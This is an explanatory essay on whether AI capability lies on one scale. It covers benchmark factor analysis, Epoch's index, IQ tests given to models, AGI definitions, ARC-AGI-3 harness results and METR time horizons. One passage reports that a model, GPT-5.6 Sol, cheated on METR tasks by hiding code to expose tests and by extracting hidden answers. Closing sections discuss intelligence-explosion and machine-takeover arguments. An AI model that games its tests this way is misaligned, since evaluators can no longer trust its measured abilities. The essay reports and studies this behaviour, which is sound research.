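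Researchers usually decide how many factors such a table contains by looking at its eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component accounts for. A component with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variance as three benchmarks, and with twelve benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the second is 0.91.

Under Kaiser's rule, a factor counts if its eigenvalue is above 1, which means it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. Zhu's second component has an eigenvalue of 0.91, just below that threshold. Parallel analysis compares each eigenvalue with those from random tables of the same size. In random tables of 96 models and twelve benchmarks, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1.57 about one time in twenty, so 0.91 is far too low. Both rules give one factor. Under a third rule, the Bayesian information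 criterion, a factor counts if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty for added complexity. This rule gives four factors for the same table.

Other studies also differ on the number of factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used five, based on a parallel analysis.

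| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 or 4, depending on the rule |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |

Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the tables. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained. To pass Kaiser's rule, a factor must account for more than 1/44 of the variance (2.3%) when there are 44 benchmarks, but more than 10% when there are ten. Parallel analysis depends on the number of models instead. Random scores for 4,395 models hardly correlate, so small factors can be distinguished from chance, whereas with 96 models the same factors could not be.

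A large first factor is compatible with several small ones. Chile, for example, is more than 4,000 kilometres long and on average less than 200 kilometres wide, so a Chilean city's latitude is almost enough to locate it. Treating Chile as one-dimensional would be an error, but a small one for many purposes.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures instead of counting factors. They used more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and tested how well each structure could separate right from wrong in held-back answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single general factor scored 0.90. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six separate factors without a general one also scored 0.95, but that structure implies that the benchmarks are uncorrelated, which they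 clearly aren't. Hardy and colleagues therefore favour a general factor with specific ones, a structure similar to Spearman's.

### Predicting a score from the others

A factor too small to count by the usual rules could still improve predictions, so Zhu also tested whether several factors predict better than one number. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as producing professional documents or handling a bank customer's request. Zhu hid the scores on one of these and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, using either a plain average or three factors. Zhu made these predictions only for models that were not used to fit the formula.

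The plain average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%, using ridge regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance, and it was about as large when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did.

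The result reversed with methods based on decision trees, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average is above a certain value. On all four work benchmarks, these methods did worse with three factors than with the average. Zhu gives more weight to ridge regression because it made the smallest errors overall, and suggests that 96 models are too few for the trees to handle the extra inputs. Favoring ridge regression is reasonable, though Zhu's plan, written before the analysis, didn't specify it. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, and a second and third probably add a little.

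### Size, date and the units of the scores

Kearns suspected that if models differ mostly along one dimension, that dimension is size, measured by how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, a model contains. He took 19 kinds of puzzle from one benchmark, such as spotting sarcasm, naming a shape from the code that draws it, and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Across 4,395 freely available models, scores on the puzzles had an average correlation of 0.64.

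He then fitted a curve for how each score rises with model size and removed the part of the score that size explained, which lowered the average correlation to 0.48. A model that does well for its size on one puzzle is therefore still likely to do well for its size on others, so size explains only part of the correlation.

Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, because companies no longer publish the size of most leading models. Date accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero.

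The differences that such adjustments remove can be real. Older children do better than younger ones on most tests. Adjusting for age shows whether children of the same age differ in a general way, but it doesn't show that older children only seem more able. Likewise, a newer or larger model may really be better at all the benchmarks. The adjusted figures are useful for choosing between models released in the same month, and the unadjusted ones for judging how far models have come.

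Each factor's share of the common variance also depends on how the scores are scaled. When Kearns analysed the raw percentages of correct answers, one factor had 72%. He then converted them to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom. On the standard version of this scale, going from 89% to 99% correct counts about six times as much as going from 50% to 60%. After the conversion, three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, even before he added size to the analysis. In Zhu's data, however, a similar conversion raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

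Improvement on a test can be measured by the share of mistakes eliminated or by the number of correct answers gained, and neither scale is obviously right. Cutting mistakes from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100 is a bigger improvement than cutting them from 50 to 40 on the first scale, but an equal one on the second. Stevens raised the same problem about psychological tests, and it matters here because factor analysis uses the size of the gaps between scores.

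### How Epoch turns many benchmarks into one score

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which, as Zhu notes, put 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. A plain average would not work, because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, and 60% on an easy benchmark shows less ability than 60% on a hard one.

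The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50%. The slope (a) determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Psychologists use the same family of curves to score human tests when different people answer different questions.

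Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 73%, while model Y has taken only a hard one and also scored 73%. We can't compare these scores directly, but a third model, Z, has taken both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Z's results put the hard benchmark 2 units above the easy one. X is 1 unit above the easy benchmark, and Y is 1 unit above the hard one, so Y is 2 units ahead of X. The formula also predicts that Y would score 95% on the easy benchmark and X would score 27% on the hard one.

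This works only if the same difference in difficulty applies to every model. If Z is unusually bad at the subject of the hard benchmark, the benchmark looks harder than it is, and the method overestimates Y's ability. With many models in Z's position, these errors tend to cancel out, unless the models all share a weakness.

The index therefore assumes that one number per model is enough. The factor studies suggest that this is a good approximation for the models and benchmarks they cover. The index doesn't require choosing a weight for each benchmark by hand, but some benchmarks still count more than others. Those with steep slopes have more influence on the result, as does any subject that many benchmarks cover. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, a model that improves only at those will rise faster than one that improves only at something else.

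Like Celsius, the scale has no natural zero, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Equal steps mean the same thing all along the scale only if scores follow the assumed curve.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems with the same average score can differ in an important way, because one may fail only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They propose a second number for generality, which is higher when a system's successes lie close together on a scale of difficulty. But by their formula, a system that solves every trivial task and nothing else counts as more general than one that solves both easy and hard tasks. The generality number could usefully supplement a measure of ability but can't replace one.

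### What makes the scores go up together

More expensive hotels tend to have better beds, breakfasts and swimming pools. One factor would therefore describe much of the difference between hotels, and star ratings make use of this. These features improve together because the owner spent more on all of them, and nobody infers that the hotel has a general capacity that improves them.

A general factor among models could have a similar explanation. Companies that can afford more computing power and better data can improve many abilities at once. They also work on all the benchmarks they know their customers will look at. Krakauer points out that psychologists' tests of people are different, because nobody designs people to do well on them.

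Models have also learned from much of the same text. Someone who reads an encyclopedia will get better at history and chemistry without improving their general ability to reason, and a model that learns from a larger share of the internet may improve across subjects in the same way. Thomson's sampling model also applies, since many benchmarks require the same skills, such as understanding the question and answering in the required format.

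Hardy and colleagues note that a large share of the entries on the leaderboard they studied are modified copies of a few originals, so 4,000 entries represent far fewer independent cases. The copies can exaggerate any pattern in the originals. Such duplication doesn't explain the general factor in Zhu's data, though, because keeping only one configuration of each model raised the factor's share to 90.2%.

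The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. In Krakauer's data, a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04 across the few models tested on both. When he added that knowledge test to his five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 62% of the variance instead of 90%, though only nine models had all six scores. Zhu left out the only benchmark with pictures because too few models had been tested on it. None of these collections includes tasks like cooking a meal or looking after a child, so a general factor in them has been shown only for the kinds of problem that people can easily set and mark on a computer.

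Dhar and colleagues likewise separate broad performance from the claim that an inner property called intelligence causes it. They imagine engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. A robot could be good at all three without having any single "athletic intelligence", and its makers could measure its breadth without assuming one. For models, then, the summary claim is well supported. The capacity claim might also be true, but correlations between benchmarks can't show that it is, just as correlations couldn't show it for Anna and Ben.

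### Where a person would stand

Even if AI models differed along exactly one dimension, it would not follow that people could be placed on the same scale. Krakauer rescales his general component so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 100, which puts GPT-4 at 58. We could use his formula to calculate a score for a doctor from her results on the same five benchmarks. But suppose she has never learned to program and scores zero on the programming benchmark. We could conclude only that she can't program, whereas a model that scored zero there would almost certainly be poor at medicine too.

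The formula works for models because models that score low on one benchmark tend to score low on the others. Before we could use it for people, we would need to establish measurement invariance, meaning that the benchmarks measure the same ability in the same way in people and models. Epoch's method would need a similar check, because it assumes that a benchmark's difficulty is the same for everyone who takes it.

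People and models would also have to take the tests under comparable conditions, and it isn't clear what those are. Many models now use calculators, search engines and programs that run code. Krakauer compares testing such a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. But if the model can use its tools, a fair comparison may require letting people use theirs too.

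### IQ tests given to language models

IQ tests seem to avoid these problems because they come with a human scale, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that what a score predicts in people may not hold for a model. So even if a model gives as many correct answers as a person with an IQ of 130, it may be misleading to say that the model has an IQ of 130.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a test based on Raven's matrices, a classic reasoning test in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a grid of nine. One version used pictures and another used letters and other symbols. In the symbol version, the test-taker either chose from eight answers or wrote one. These are the percentages of correct answers for nine people and three of the models.

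| | Symbols, choosing an answer | Symbols, writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |

All three models scored above the human average when the questions were multiple-choice. When the questions required written answers, Claude Sonnet 4 scored below the human average, and GPT-5 went from last of the three models to first. The human average hardly changed between the two formats.

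The difference between symbols and pictures was more striking. People in an earlier study got 81% of the picture puzzles right, far more than the nine people tested on symbols did, but the models as a group did worse with pictures than with symbols. If the symbol puzzles were simply harder, both groups should have done worse on them, so a single level of reasoning ability per test-taker can't account for both results. Someone who used only the symbol version might conclude that the best models reason at least as well as people, while someone who used only the pictures could easily conclude that they reason worse.

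This is what a failure of measurement invariance would look like, but the study didn't formally test for one. A formal test would require many people and many models to answer the same questions. In this study, nine people took the symbol version, different people took the picture version, and the two versions contained different puzzles. Later models may also be better at reading pictures, which would narrow the gap.

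Another test measures working memory in people. The test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and loses marks for reopening a box they should know is empty. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. Models always got the record, because they keep no memory of their own between turns. Most of the difficulty for people was in remembering, which the models didn't have to do, yet several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a written description that contained no new information.

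Raven's matrices, which psychologists regard as a standard measure of fluid intelligence in people, may not indicate general ability in AI models. In a study by Haznitrama and colleagues, models' scores on the picture version correlated only 0.09 with their average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, though this figure is very imprecise because it comes from at most ten models. The models' average across all three tests in the study, including the matrices, correlated 0.86 with the same benchmarks.

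Another problem is that a model may have seen a published test's questions in its training text. A psychologist wouldn't accept the result of a person who had studied the answers beforehand. Kearns also cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed how well models did. A person's IQ score would be of little use if it depended on such details. Haznitrama and colleagues reduced the risk that models had already seen the symbol puzzles by having a program generate new ones.

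Haznitrama and colleagues compared which parts of the tests were hard for each of the ten models and for each person. The patterns for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human pattern about as well as people's patterns agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models showed no agreement or tended to do better where people did worse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may therefore be easier to compare with people, but a similar order of difficulty isn't enough for measurement invariance. The same puzzles could be hardest for both a person and a model, yet require a different level of ability from each.

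## What it means to say that machines have surpassed humans

Some language models outscore people on puzzles made of symbols but do worse than people when the puzzles are pictures. Anyone who says that machines have surpassed humans therefore has to say at what. The statement can mean at least five things: that machines are better at one task, better on a weighted average of many tasks, better at most tasks, better at every task, or more likely to win when their interests conflict with ours.

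### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a person and a machine take five tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Chess | Translation | Diagnosis | Planning a trip | Minding a toddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Machine | 100 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 10 |

The machine is better at chess. To establish that, we only need to give both of them the same task under comparable conditions.

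The machine is also better at most of the tasks, four out of five. Yet the person has the higher average, 70 to 68, because the machine scores so low on childcare. If chess counts twice, the machine leads by 73 to 67. Of the five claims, only the one about averages needs a single scale, because to compare averages we have to put chess and childcare into the same units and decide how much each counts.

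Like an average, a count of wins depends on how we divide up the tasks, but it doesn't always produce a scale. Suppose Anna beats Ben at chess and translation, Ben beats Carl at chess and diagnosis, and Carl beats Anna at translation and diagnosis. Each beats the next at two of the three tasks, so we can't give each person a single score that ranks the winner of every pair higher. To show that a machine is better than people at most tasks, we need a fair sample of tasks, and a list of problems that a computer can mark automatically probably isn't one.

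Dominance, the claim that the machine is better than people at everything, fails because a toddler can still do some things better. The claim is hard to prove because a single exception refutes it. Even a machine with a 95% chance of beating people at each of 50 unrelated tasks has only about an 8% chance of beating them at all 50.

Whether a person or a machine wins a conflict depends on the abilities and resources that decide it. The machine will beat the person to a chess prize but lose to them for a job as a nanny. Money, allies and control of the power supply matter too. A high average score across tasks is therefore weak evidence of who would win a conflict. Better evidence would come from similar contests, or from tests of the abilities that decide them.

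All five claims also leave open which humans the machines are compared with. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that whether a machine is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on which people take the tests, which tasks they do, and what help and effort the testers allow. A machine can translate better than the average person but worse than a professional translator.

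### Which claim the definitions make

Researchers use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence for machines that have matched or surpassed people. Several well-known definitions of these terms are versions of the claim that machines match or surpass people at every task.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This differs from dominance by allowing a few exceptions ("virtually all") and requiring a wide margin ("greatly"). The definition doesn't need a single scale, although someone has to decide which domains are of interest.

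Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). By that standard, he thought the systems of January 2026 were "nowhere near" AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that we were already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. The two may disagree about what the systems can do, but they could also agree about that and differ only because Altman's definition of AGI is less demanding.

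Expert surveys have used a definition that is more demanding in another way, because it includes cost. Aguilera Briones cites one that requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts' median forecast for this was 2047. A machine that did everything better but cost more than a worker's wages would not qualify.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's ARC puzzles, applies the claim about every task to learning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. OpenAI's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues criticised, is limited to most economically valuable work.

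| Definition | Tasks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Nearly all domains of interest, by a wide margin | Humans |
| Hassabis's AGI | All cognitive capabilities | Humans, including the greatest |
| Expert surveys | Every task, and more cheaply | Human workers |
| ARC Prize's AGI | Learning any skill | A human learner |
| OpenAI's AGI | Most economically valuable work | Humans |

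Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The result depended on the definition of AGI. The claim passed under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on human test batteries or on learning. The result was unclear under economic definitions, because there was no evidence that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another researcher might sort them differently. But "many tasks" is a weaker claim than "most" or "all", so its failure under the stricter definitions isn't surprising.

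### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does use a weighted average. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers started from the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy and its successors, adapted human tests for ten of them, and gave each 10% of the total score.

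| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. It scores 72% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each count three times as much as the other abilities, but 46% if the three kinds of memory are given that extra weight instead. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many weightings other than their equal one are possible and could be reasonable.

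Two conclusions don't depend on how the ten abilities are weighted. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all of them, so no weighting puts it behind. And a system qualifies as AGI only if it scores 100%, which requires full marks on every ability as long as each one counts for something. The weights therefore don't affect which systems qualify, only how close the others seem to be.

That requirement is stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, so many graduates would presumably fall short. The scores also stop at full marks. A machine gets no credit for doing arithmetic a thousand times faster than a person, so the total can't show how far a machine has surpassed humans.

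An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, although it would forget each day's work by the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the formula instead. For ten scores, he uses

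M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean. For two scores, 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18.

Fourati calculates an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, using a total one point higher than the one in the table. The geometric mean is 16% and the harmonic mean is 0%. He proposes measuring general intelligence by averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%.

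The 16% depends heavily on what replaces GPT-5's zero for storing memories, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with roughly a millionth of full marks. If he had used a hundredth, the result would have been about 39%. He also imagines a successor that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%.

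Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, better than 58% does. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on these puzzles. This is weak support, because GPT-5's low total comes mainly from its lack of long-term memory, and solving a puzzle doesn't require remembering anything from one day to the next. He is right that an average can hide a crippling weakness, but how much a weakness matters depends on the work. A translator, for example, can translate a document without remembering the ones from the day before.

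### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

People who agree on the tasks can still disagree about the score. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and learn how things in the game behave. The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes, because a player who learns quickly wastes fewer actions.

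A model connects to a game through software called a harness. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only any notes the model writes from one turn to the next. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. This harness kept the model's reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations to fit in the model's memory.

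The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before each answer. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the setting, while with OpenAI's features it never scored below 96.7%.

To find out which of two models is better, we should test both with the standard harness, just as we would compare two drivers in the same car. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a large improvement.

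The answer is less obvious if we want to compare Astra with people. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six once its software kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no human player had. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. That is a reasonable demand of an AGI, but not a reason to think the lower score is the better comparison with a person.

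The comparison also needs a definition of human performance. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat, but the baseline is still far from the best human performance. With OpenAI's features and the highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

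Astra therefore surpassed a typical successful player on most levels, but it failed to beat the baseline on 4% of them. The result doesn't show how it compares with the best players. People probably still cost less. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000. At the rates ARC Prize paid its participants, that would pay for more than 1,000 attempts at a game, even if every attempt earned the completion bonus.

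OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that launched the benchmark, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". These statements are compatible. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement on the test, but the test covers games with fixed rules and definite goals, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. It does admit that it was wrong to predict that machines would keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games.

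### Measuring tasks by how long people take

ARC-AGI-3 has a maximum score, so it can't separate models that reach it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes.

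METR records how long people take to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours, its horizon is one hour. It still fails half of the one-hour tasks, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can replace a person for an hour.

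The time horizon puts models on a single scale for these tasks, in units that anyone can understand. But it can't place people on that scale, because it measures each task by how long people take to do it. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has surpassed someone who can work for only eight hours.

The scale also assumes that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for models, but copying out a long table of numbers would take a person hours and a computer almost no time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing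 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A model's estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, though none of the models had changed.

A different problem arose with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

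| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

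Whether cheating should count as a failure depends on which claim we are testing. It is a failure if we want to know whether Sol can write the software and it steals the answer. But if we want to know who would win a conflict, we should be measuring the ability to find weaknesses in the rules that the testers missed, and counting it as a failure makes the machine look weaker than it is.

METR published a new set of results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially,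 but the models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is how companies train the models. A program can check a proof or a piece of code and reward the model millions of times for getting it right. A good choice of research topic is much harder to reward, because nobody may know for months whether it was good. Models therefore improve more easily at tasks that are easy to mark, so a benchmark made of those tasks will tend to exaggerate how broadly a model has improved.

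Naam makes a similar complaint about time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that models have much shorter horizons on real research than on benchmarks, citing OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. A gap is plausible because real work is messier than a test. But an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so subtracting one set of figures from the other doesn't give the size of the gap.

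### Felten and the centre fielder

These measurements show machines ahead at some things and behind at others, as Kevin Kelly would expect. He had concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in 2017 in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. He pointed out that playing centre field in baseball also takes many skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Yet every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten, because they beat him at each skill.

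Comparing a person with today's AI systems is harder, like choosing between two professional athletes when one runs faster and the other hits harder. Felten agrees that machines are better than us at some aspects of intelligence and worse at others. He expects them to overtake us gradually, in more and more of these aspects, rather than on a single date.

A reader of the post objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs but may not know the components of intelligence. This is the weakest point in the comparison. The rules of baseball determine which skills help a team to win, but intelligence has no such rules, so we can always add another dimension and find that the machine is behind on it.

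Felten's argument still works if we ask about a particular purpose. A professional baseball player may sing worse than Felten, but nobody would hesitate to put the player in centre field. So even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could lead on all the ones that matter for some purpose. We would need tests to find out whether any machine does.

### Whether arguments about risk need a scale

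Some people care about this question mainly because they fear that machines could take control from humans. Kelly's argument is partly meant to reassure them. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that it shouldn't. If a machine's abilities let it pursue its goals more effectively than we can pursue ours, we lose, even if we call those abilities a different style of thinking rather than "higher intelligence". On this view, the important skills are those for solving problems that matter for influencing the world, and there may be few such problems.

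In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a still better machine, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good's definition requires the machine to be better than people at every intellectual task, but his argument for the explosion relies only on its ability to design machines. A machine that was superb at designing AI systems but bad at poetry would serve the argument equally well.

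Hendrycks and colleagues likewise list dangerous kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI. One could engineer a virus that causes a pandemic, and another could carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids. Neither would have to match an educated adult at everything. A commenter in the online discussion *Horizontal vs vertical generality* says that an AI could improve itself without being able to drive a car, eat with a spoon or hold a conversation in real time.

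The best reply is that each of these "few" tasks consists of many others. To improve itself without help, an AI would have to do everything that a company's research staff do, including choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that it would also need electricity and hardware, which people now provide. A conflict with humanity would involve an even wider range of tasks. Chess players can't unplug their opponent or change the rules, but people who were losing a conflict with a machine would try both. The machine might need to be good at almost every kind of contest its opponents could start.

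Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel both argue that no device can be the best at everything. This suggests that people could defend themselves with specialised AIs that each beat a generalist at a particular task. The blog post answers that many limits on human intelligence come from biology. A brain has to run on little energy, fit through the birth canal and survive infections, and a computer doesn't. A machine also needn't be the best possible at anything, only better than our defences. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that humans are close to the limit. It doesn't show that a generalist would beat a team of people with specialised machines, which would depend on who had more resources and better information.

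The two sides disagree about how many abilities decide a conflict and whether one machine could have them all. Neither position requires a single scale of intelligence. The blog post acknowledges that we don't know which abilities decide a conflict, which also makes it hard to choose tests that would warn us in time.

Claims about how fast intelligence is growing need a single scale. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, so it is meaningful only if equal steps along that index represent equal improvements.

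The same investigation looked at who does the research, a question that requires no index. Humans were still in control, and much of the acceleration came from using the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that models working alone would soon contribute more. If research depends on judgment, the useless tests that models designed for METR suggest that people will remain necessary for a while. But a machine that can run thousands of experiments and check the results automatically may need less judgment than a person who has time for only ten.
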